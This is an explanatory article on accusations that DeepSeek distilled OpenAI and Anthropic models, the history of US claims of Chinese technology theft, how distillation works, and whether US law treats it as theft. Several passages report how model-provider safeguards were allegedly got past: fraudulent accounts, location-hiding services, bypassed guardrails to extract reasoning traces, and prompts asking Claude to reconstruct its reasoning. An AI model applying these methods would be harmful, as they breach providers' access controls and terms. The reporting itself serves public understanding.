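# The DeepSeek distillation accusation and the history of US claims of Chinese technology theft

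## The January 2025 accusation and the earlier charges against China

In January 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of training its AI models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had. Training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Politicians and journalists soon described the accusation as the latest in a long series. For more than a decade the United States had accused Chinese companies, and often the Chinese state, of taking American technology by hacking, recruiting insiders and making foreign firms hand it over in return for access to the Chinese market.

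### The claims of 28 and 29 January

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Few models could do this at the time, and the best known was OpenAI's o1, released in preview the previous September. DeepSeek said that R1 matched or beat the leading American models on a range of standard tests and had cost a fraction as much to build. On Monday 27 January shares in companies tied to AI, among them Nvidia and Microsoft, lost almost $1 trillion in value, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Much of the fall was a reaction to DeepSeek's statement that it had cost $5.6 million to train V3, the model underlying R1. As O'Brien and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, that sum covered only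 the training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Sacks told Fox News the next day that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", and that he expected American companies to spend the coming months trying to prevent further distillation. Asked whether DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property, he said only that it was "possible", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He was far more confident about the distillation than about the theft, but much of the later commentary did not distinguish between them.

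OpenAI was even more careful. According to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025), the company told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected that DeepSeek was behind it. In Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), the company said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". Fox News carried a different statement, which did not name DeepSeek. In it, OpenAI said that companies based in China, "and others", were constantly trying to distil American models, and promised to work with the US government against efforts by "adversaries and competitors to take US technology".

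The most specific claim came from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies began to investigate. The activity might have broken OpenAI's terms of service, or the group might have been bypassing OpenAI's limits on how much data a customer could obtain.

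Neither accuser published any evidence. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that OpenAI declined to give details when asked, and that it would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data. Users had noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, took this as a sign that DeepSeek had trained on millions of ChatGPT conversations. O'Brien and Chan cautioned that chatbots often make things up, so the mistake does not prove theft. DeepSeek did not respond to reporters that week. Its research papers openly described distilling its own R1 into smaller models that Meta and Alibaba had made freely available, and mentioned OpenAI only to compare results.

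Nobody alleged that DeepSeek had broken into a computer or bribed an employee. Bloomberg wrote of individuals "exfiltrating" data, a word common in reports of network intrusions, but those people were sending requests to a service that OpenAI sells. Officials still discussed the matter in the terms of earlier theft accusations. eWeek's *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of Knowledge Distillation* reports that Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said at his confirmation hearing that week that the government might have to do more to protect American AI companies from intellectual property theft.

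### Hacking

An indictment in May 2014 did much to shape the older view of Chinese technology theft. A grand jury in Pennsylvania charged five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit that specialised in computer espionage, with hacking American companies. The US Department of Justice named Westinghouse, SolarWorld and United States Steel among the victims. According to the prosecutors, the hackers stole technical designs for nuclear plant components from Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, and cost and production figures from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker. The charges included computer fraud, theft of trade secrets (information that has value because its owner keeps it secret) and economic espionage, which is trade secret theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

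No American prosecutor had charged state-sponsored hackers before. The Justice Department had little hope of arresting serving Chinese officers, and none of the five charged has stood trial. The charges were partly diplomatic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes them as part of a wider effort to establish an international norm against hacking for commercial gain. The United States spies on foreign governments itself, so it wanted a norm that would allow spying for the state but not for the state's companies. China rejected the charges as fabricated, summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

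In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding, on terms Washington wanted, that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had dropped steeply, although the drop had begun in 2014, before the understanding. But in late 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade policy, wrote that Chinese cyber theft had grown more frequent and sophisticated since March of that year, a finding quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*.

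### Insiders

An employee can copy a company's files without having to hack in from outside. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, was once the biggest customer of AMSC, a Massachusetts company whose software ran Sinovel's turbines. Sinovel paid a former AMSC employee to copy that software and then cancelled about $800 million of business with AMSC, according to the law firm Orrick. AMSC lost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce.

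Prosecutors charged Sinovel in 2013. A Wisconsin jury convicted it in January 2018 after an 11-day trial, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, and the court sentenced it in July. The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed a $1.5 million fine, the largest the statute allowed. The US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* also records restitution of $32.5 million at once and $25 million within a year, which together come to about a tenth of the loss. The case is among the best documented of its kind. It was a commercial case, and the charges did not require prosecutors to show that the Chinese government took part in the theft.

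The case closest to AI is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes material on the design of Google's own AI chips, the software they use to communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. While still employed by Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach international standards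 in computing power.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and the Justice Department announced the first conviction for economic espionage in AI. On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts because the government had not proved that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese state. The evidence suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The Justice Department had presented the case as a matter of national security, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s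 espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes what remains without the espionage counts as a serious but ordinary theft.

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, two years of supervised release and restitution of nearly $190,000. Reports also mention a fine but disagree on the amount. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

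Meanwhile, in October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, under a 2023 law against significant theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge set those counts aside.

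Prosecutors have proved a state role in other cases. In 2021 an Ohio jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal jet engine secrets from GE Aviation, and the court later sentenced him to twenty years. But in the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise for economic espionage, the government accused the Pangang group of a decades-long scheme to obtain DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, then dropped the case mid-trial and gave up the right to bring it again. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* called the about-face remarkable. An earlier jury had convicted an American consultant, Walter Liew, of economic espionage over the same process, so the dropped case is better evidence that the company was hard to prosecute than that nobody took the secrets.

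### Forced technology transfer

Much of the technology at issue changed hands without any crime, so indictments are little use against such transfers. China long required foreign companies in some industries to work through joint ventures with Chinese partners. A foreign carmaker, for example, could own no more than half of its Chinese plant. American officials argued that such rules, together with opaque licensing procedures, let Chinese authorities demand technology as a condition of entering the market, a practice known as forced technology transfer. The foreign companies signed contracts, but in the American view they had no real choice.

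The Trump administration turned to trade law. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the USTR investigate a foreign government's practices and retaliate if it finds them unfair, without a trial or a defendant. The USTR's March 2018 report found that China pressured foreign companies to transfer technology, used licensing rules that kept American firms from setting market terms, directed investments and acquisitions aimed at foreign technology, and backed intrusions into commercial networks. A USTR fact sheet put the harm to the American economy at $50 billion a year or more. According to another USTR summary, government experts calculated this figure as an annual average over three years, but the fact sheets do not include the calculation.

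The first of the tariffs that followed, 25 per cent on $34 billion of Chinese goods, took effect on 6 July 2018, the day Sinovel was sentenced, as BSS's *US hits Chinese firm Sinovel with $1.5 mn fine for stealing technology* (2018) noted. By November, the United States had used the report as the basis for tariffs on $250 billion of goods, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR, in updated 301 report, says China has not checked unfair policies*.

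China's government denied coercion in a September 2018 white paper, describing the transfers as voluntary contracts that had benefited both sides. Some American economists partly agreed. Nicholas Lardy of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out that China's payments for foreign licences and royalties had grown to nearly $30 billion in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it simply takes the technology it wants. The counterargument is that these figures also include below-market payments that companies accepted under pressure, and that few companies will publicly criticise a government that can shut them out of its market.

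China revised the licensing regulations that the United States had challenged at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a foreign investment law that took effect in January 2020 barred officials from forcing technology transfers. In the Phase One agreement, signed that month, both countries promised not to require or pressure companies to transfer technology in connection with acquisitions, joint ventures or other investments. The United States cut some tariffs but kept the 25 per cent duties on most of the rest. Later that year, a WTO panel ruled that the American tariffs it had examined broke trade rules. The United States appealed to an appellate body that no longer had enough members to hear a case, so the ruling did not take effect.

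### The size of the losses

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from the IP Commission, a private panel led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. In 2017 it estimated that intellectual property theft cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. The commission called China the main offender, but its estimate covers theft by every country. Speakers often quote the upper figure as if it covered only Chinese theft.

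The estimate adds up counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets. Trade secrets make up about four fifths of the lower figure and nine tenths of the upper one, but nobody measured these losses directly. The commission took a range of 1 to 3 per cent of American GDP from an earlier study, whose researchers had reasoned by analogy from estimates of other hidden activities, such as corruption, tax evasion and drug trafficking. Applied to an $18 trillion economy, that range gives $180 billion to $540 billion.

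Stephen Roach, an economist at Yale and a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, dismissed this as dubious modelling, and the estimate is difficult to defend. The size of the drug trade has no known relation to the value of stolen engineering files. One company's loss can also overstate the loss to the economy, since its customers may move to another American supplier, and a stolen design is worth little to a thief who cannot use it. The estimate could also be too low, because companies hide thefts from their shareholders and sometimes never discover them. AMSC's $550 million is a firmer figure because a court determined it, but it covers only one company, and no one has enough such findings to calculate a national total.

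### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which made Chinese economic espionage a separate priority. The programme ran until February 2022, and its record shows that suspicion can go far beyond what is proved. Journalists who reviewed the 50 indictments on the department's web page in late 2021 found that about a fifth concerned economic espionage and only three alleged a transfer of secrets to Chinese agents. The largest group, 38 per cent, accused academics of fraud for not disclosing ties to Chinese institutions. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, partly defended the programme, saying that the disclosure cases reached court first because espionage takes longer to investigate.

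Many of those cases failed in court. The first to go to trial was that of Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. After 21 months of surveillance turned up no spying, prosecutors charged him with hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the order. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. In July 2024, an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas, for a false statement, because the government had not shown that the omission mattered. ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher* reports that the case began as an espionage inquiry.

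When the department closed the programme, it acknowledged a perception that it had treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal, and said it would pursue the threat from the Chinese government by other means. The law professor Margaret Lewis had said the underlying mistake was to confuse individual motives with a country's policy goals. Chhabria found much the same gap in the evidence against Ding, although his theft was real. A Chinese beneficiary does not by itself prove a Chinese government operation, whether the accused is a company or a professor.

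### What the earlier cases have in common

Four features recur in the cases that held up in court and in the government's trade findings, though few cases have all of them. Distillation can be checked for each feature.

- A secret or protected thing. AMSC's software and Google's chip designs were trade secrets, which their owners had kept from competitors. The technology in joint ventures was often patented or confidential.
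- A wrongful way of getting it, whether by breaking into a network, by paying someone to betray an employer or by abusing a government's power over market access. The last of these is the most contested, because the foreign company agreed to the deal.
- A state role. It defines forced transfer and was central to the 2014 indictment and to Xu's conviction. The Sinovel charges did not depend on one, and in Ding's case the government failed to prove it.
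- A lasting gain to the taker, who keeps the technology and can go on using it without the owner. Sinovel could run its turbines without buying from AMSC, although this did not save the company, which the Shanghai stock exchange delisted in 2020.

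## How distillation works and the evidence that DeepSeek used American models

Distillation means training one model on text written by another, called the teacher. The developer needs only that text, not the teacher's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or access to the computers it runs on. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher's provider, and US officials call large-scale unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation".

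### From a question to a trained student

DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of distillation, with its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues, includes one of the mathematics questions they used. The task is to find the only whole number n for which the minimum value of a sum of square roots is also a whole number. An early version of R1 answered with a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The model tried a geometric approach, switched to calculus, reduced the minimum to √(n⁴ + 289) and found that n had to be 12. It then checked the answer by substituting 12 into the formula, which gave 145.

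DeepSeek's researchers then collected several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, which they identified by fixed rules or by having another model compare each answer with a known solution. They also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

The student then learns to predict the text that remains. It receives the question and the start of the saved trace, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, somewhat shorter than a word on average.) The training software adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's actual token becomes more probable, then does the same for the next one. For a question x and a saved text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training reduces the quantity

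L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's weights and p_θ for the probability it gives to each token. The sum shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's text. After enough examples, the student writes similar steps for questions that were not in the collection.

Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can run it immediately, while someone who distills it gets only what the collected answers contain and still needs a capable base model and the computing power to train it.

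A developer can also use the teacher only to grade answers. The student writes answers, the teacher scores them, and the developer trains the student through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for high-scoring answers. The teacher's judgement shapes the student, although the student never trains on the teacher's sentences. DeepSeek used V3 this way when building R1. V3 compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of those comparisons to train the system that rewarded R1 for being helpful.

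### What 800,000 examples can do

DeepSeek's final collection held 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. About three quarters were mathematics or code. The researchers used it to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent. GPT-4o did much better on graduate-level science questions, and each model beat the other on one of two programming tests, so the small model had learned a way of doing mathematics without surpassing GPT-4o in every subject.

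The researchers also compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of an Alibaba base model with 32 billion weights on R1's examples, and another by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The figures are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 |
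| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

R1 itself scored 79.8 on the AIME, so the distilled copy achieved most of its performance. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, DeepSeek estimated that creating the examples cost $10,000, while the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, the experimental model from which R1 descends, cost $202,000. A competitor who could get equally good traces from someone else's model would avoid the cost of reinforcement learning and much of the research behind it.

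That gives a developer a motive to distil, but the same paper describes how to build a reasoning model without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model without worked solutions, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training.

### The House report and DeepSeek's answer

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued the first official finding on 16 April 2025, in a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee chairman's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), instead presented the unlawful training as fact.

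The evidence came largely from American AI companies. CyberScoop reported that industry leaders told the committee DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for American models. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees bypassed the company's guardrails to extract "reasoning outputs". This claim was more specific than anything OpenAI said in January. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the full traces would have been valuable to a competitor. But Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had influenced the committee's report, so the report adds detail to the company's accusation but does not independently confirm it.

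DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The researchers say in the supplement that they trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models. They also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

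These denials cover only part of the training. The statement about web pages applies only to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the answer to the referees applies only to reasoning examples. About 200,000 of R1's later training examples covered other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and some of these came from an older V3 collection. Neither statement rules out ChatGPT answers among these 200,000 examples.

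The web pages could have mattered too, because reinforcement learning can only reward a good answer if the model already produces it some of the time. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, explained that if the right answer is among a model's 15 most likely guesses, this training can move it to first place. OpenAI's text may therefore have helped R1 even if no one at DeepSeek set out to collect it. That text probably did not include o1's reasoning, because DeepSeek says V3's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1 in preview.

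DeepSeek also tried its method on a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, which also predates o1. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's traces, but it cannot show what data DeepSeek used to train R1.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, took a similar view. He could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that DeepSeek had not needed them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The published evidence is limited, however, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek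 Transparency Report* says the company discloses nothing about how it acquires data, and a commentary described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* objects that the paper's account of this is opaque.

### What outsiders can detect

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and study it. The weights don't include a list of the texts R1 was trained on, so outsiders have to infer the training data from what the model writes. They can ask it who made it, or train a classifier to recognise different models' writing styles and see which model R1 most resembles.

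A strong resemblance to ChatGPT would suggest that R1 was trained on ChatGPT's text, but not whether DeepSeek collected that text through OpenAI's API, found it on web pages or took it from someone else's public dataset. DeepSeek has already admitted to training on ChatGPT text from web pages, which makes tests of style much less informative.

In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an updated version of R1. TheZvi wrote in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that the company's claim to have done no distillation "now seems questionable". Even if testing supported that doubt about the May version, it would be weak evidence about the model released in January.

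A watermark could give better evidence. The provider would slightly bias its model's word choices in a pattern only it knows how to detect, and a student trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. But the provider has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers. To rule out text copied from the web, it would also need a different pattern for each suspected customer.

Providers can see a customer's accounts, payments, network addresses and prompts, but normally not what the customer does with the answers. The R1 paper reports that DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for testing, as a judge in two benchmarks. But such tests need relatively few requests and would not explain the large volume of data that Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw leaving OpenAI's API in late 2024.

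### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's count

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that OpenAI said this had continued over the past year while DeepSeek prepared a new model.

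OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China, so a developer there has to disguise their location to use it for any purpose, including a harmless one. Collecting answers by code is also the normal way to use an API. The memo supports the claim that DeepSeek employees broke OpenAI's access rules, but more evidence would be needed to show that the answers were used to train a model.

Eleven days later, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came closer to showing this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed just over 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, more than 13 million to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot.

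The content of DeepSeek's requests is stronger evidence of distillation than their number. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces reasoning traces suitable for training. Others had Claude grade answers against criteria, as a reward system for reinforcement learning would. A third group asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

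This is the best public evidence that DeepSeek used an American model to make training material. But it comes from Anthropic, a competitor that described its records without publishing them and used the same post to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

Anthropic also gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity, so its post doesn't establish a connection to R1. Anthropic had stronger evidence of timing for MiniMax. It detected that campaign while MiniMax was still training a model, and saw nearly half the campaign's traffic move to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release.

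A collection the size of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges is negligible for pre-training but substantial for fine-tuning. If the exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, close to the average in R1's own examples, they would total 0.75 billion tokens, about 0.005 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. R1's fine-tuning collection, at about 4.3 billion tokens, was only 0.03 per cent of that amount. It contained 800,000 examples, and the exchanges equal nearly a fifth of that number. This rough calculation of scale does not show that any of the exchanges trained R1, and some of them were grading tasks.

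### The joint advisory and its dates

By 2026, some people in Washington treated the connection to R1 as settled. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said in testimony to the House committee that April that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1". DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so if the attack began that year, the company had less than three weeks to collect the data, train the model and release it.

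The US government made a more detailed case in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it had ordered or organised them.

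The agencies contradicted DeepSeek's account, saying the company had distilled American models since at least late 2024 to generate training data for several of its models, including R1. They also called its $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the data obtained this way. The charge deserves weight because it comes from intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which may hold evidence they cannot publish.

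The supporting detail is much less convincing. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but eight of the twelve were publicly released after R1.

| Teacher model | Public release | Next release in DeepSeek's R1 and V3 series |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
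| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

Later versions could explain part of the list if "R1 and V3" means every model in the two series. DeepSeek could then have used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the Gemini models for its spring updates. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, so if DeepSeek used it, it was more likely for a later version. But the list still conflicts with the agencies' own dates, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to a version released near the end of the year.

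The list looks carelessly compiled in other ways. It includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI has only sold models with similar names. Among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled is gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI without evading access limits. The list for DeepSeek leaves out o1, the reasoning model that people compared R1 to in January 2025. The skills that DeepSeek supposedly extracted are mostly in areas like legal work, coaching and creative writing, but R1 became famous for mathematics and code.

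The agencies may well be right that DeepSeek distilled American models in 2025, and Anthropic's account supports this. But most of their list concerns models that DeepSeek could not have used to train the version of R1 released in January 2025. For that version, the public evidence is still mainly what OpenAI and Microsoft say they saw in late 2024.

China has called the distillation charges "groundless". DeepSeek has given no detailed reply since the one in *Nature*, which concerns R1 and came before the OpenAI memo, Anthropic's post and the advisory.

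## Whether American law treats distillation as theft

Congress has not made distillation an offence, so even if DeepSeek admitted distilling another company's model, a court would have to apply older law on contracts, copyright, trade secrets and computer crime to decide whether it had stolen anything. Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how a developer gained access to the teacher model and on which contracts and statutes limit that access.

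An OpenAI employee who copies a model's weights onto a drive and sells them to a competitor has plainly stolen a trade secret, much as Linwei Ding did at Google. The law is less clear about a company that opens OpenAI accounts under false names, pays its bills, collects 100,000 answers from the same model and trains a rival model on them.

### Contract

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A company that distills OpenAI's models to train a rival breaks the terms it accepted when it opened its accounts. *Distilling the arguments down* points out that AI companies rely on contract law rather than intellectual property law against distillation.

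DeepSeek's best defence against a contract claim is preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract claims arise under state law. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York used this rule to reject a claim that Google had broken a website's terms by copying song lyrics from it. DeepSeek would argue that if OpenAI has no copyright in its model's answers, it should not get the same control through its terms of use.

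Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which favours OpenAI. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that barred commercial use. The listings could not be copyrighted, but the court enforced the licence because a contract binds only those who accept it, while copyright binds everyone. OpenAI's clause also restricts a particular use of the answers, not copying in general, so it would probably survive a preemption challenge in most courts. But a company that bought the answers from a reseller could say it never accepted any terms. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists both preemption and the lack of a direct agreement among the hurdles.

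OpenAI might not recover much even if it won. At the $60 per million tokens it charged for o1's output, a rival that bought 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would already have paid it $30,000. To recover more, OpenAI would have to show which customers it lost to the rival, and that it lost them because of the answers rather than the rival's own research. It would then have to collect the money, and Chinese courts have enforced only a handful of American judgments. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce, because China and the United States have both joined the convention on recognising such awards, but OpenAI would still have to prove how much it was owed.

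Breach of contract is therefore the easiest wrong to prove, but it is also one of the hardest to get a serious penalty for. The employee breaks a contract too, but OpenAI would hardly need to rely on that breach.

### Copyright

In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture and listed his image-generating system as its only author. A person who contributes enough to a machine's output may still have a copyright claim, but the US Copyright Office considers prompts alone generally not enough. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the office also rejected arguments that the law had to change because foreign companies were distilling American models.

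OpenAI could argue that people shaped the answers, since its staff and contractors write and grade examples during training, but that influence is remote from any particular sentence. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that most model providers do the same. OpenAI might say that a customer who lied about its identity cannot rely on the assignment, but cancelling it would return only the rights OpenAI originally had, and it may have had none.

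Philipp concludes in *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law, although she thinks lawmakers need to re-examine the rules. Her conclusion about existing law looks right for the company in the example. A copyright claim against the employee might also fail, because training software, not a person, sets the numbers in the weights. A claim over any program code copied with the weights would be much easier to win.

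### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects trade secrets whose owners take reasonable steps to guard them. Acquiring a trade secret is unlawful only if it is done by "improper means", which include bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The act expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

Distillation looks a lot like reverse engineering. The company doing it never sees the weights, and it receives the kind of answers that OpenAI sends to any paying customer. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that such answers are hard to call secret. OpenAI would reply that the false names make the method improper. The statute lists misrepresentation among improper means, and the drafters of the model state law behind the federal definition commented that anyone who reverse engineers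 a product must first obtain it "by a fair and honest means".

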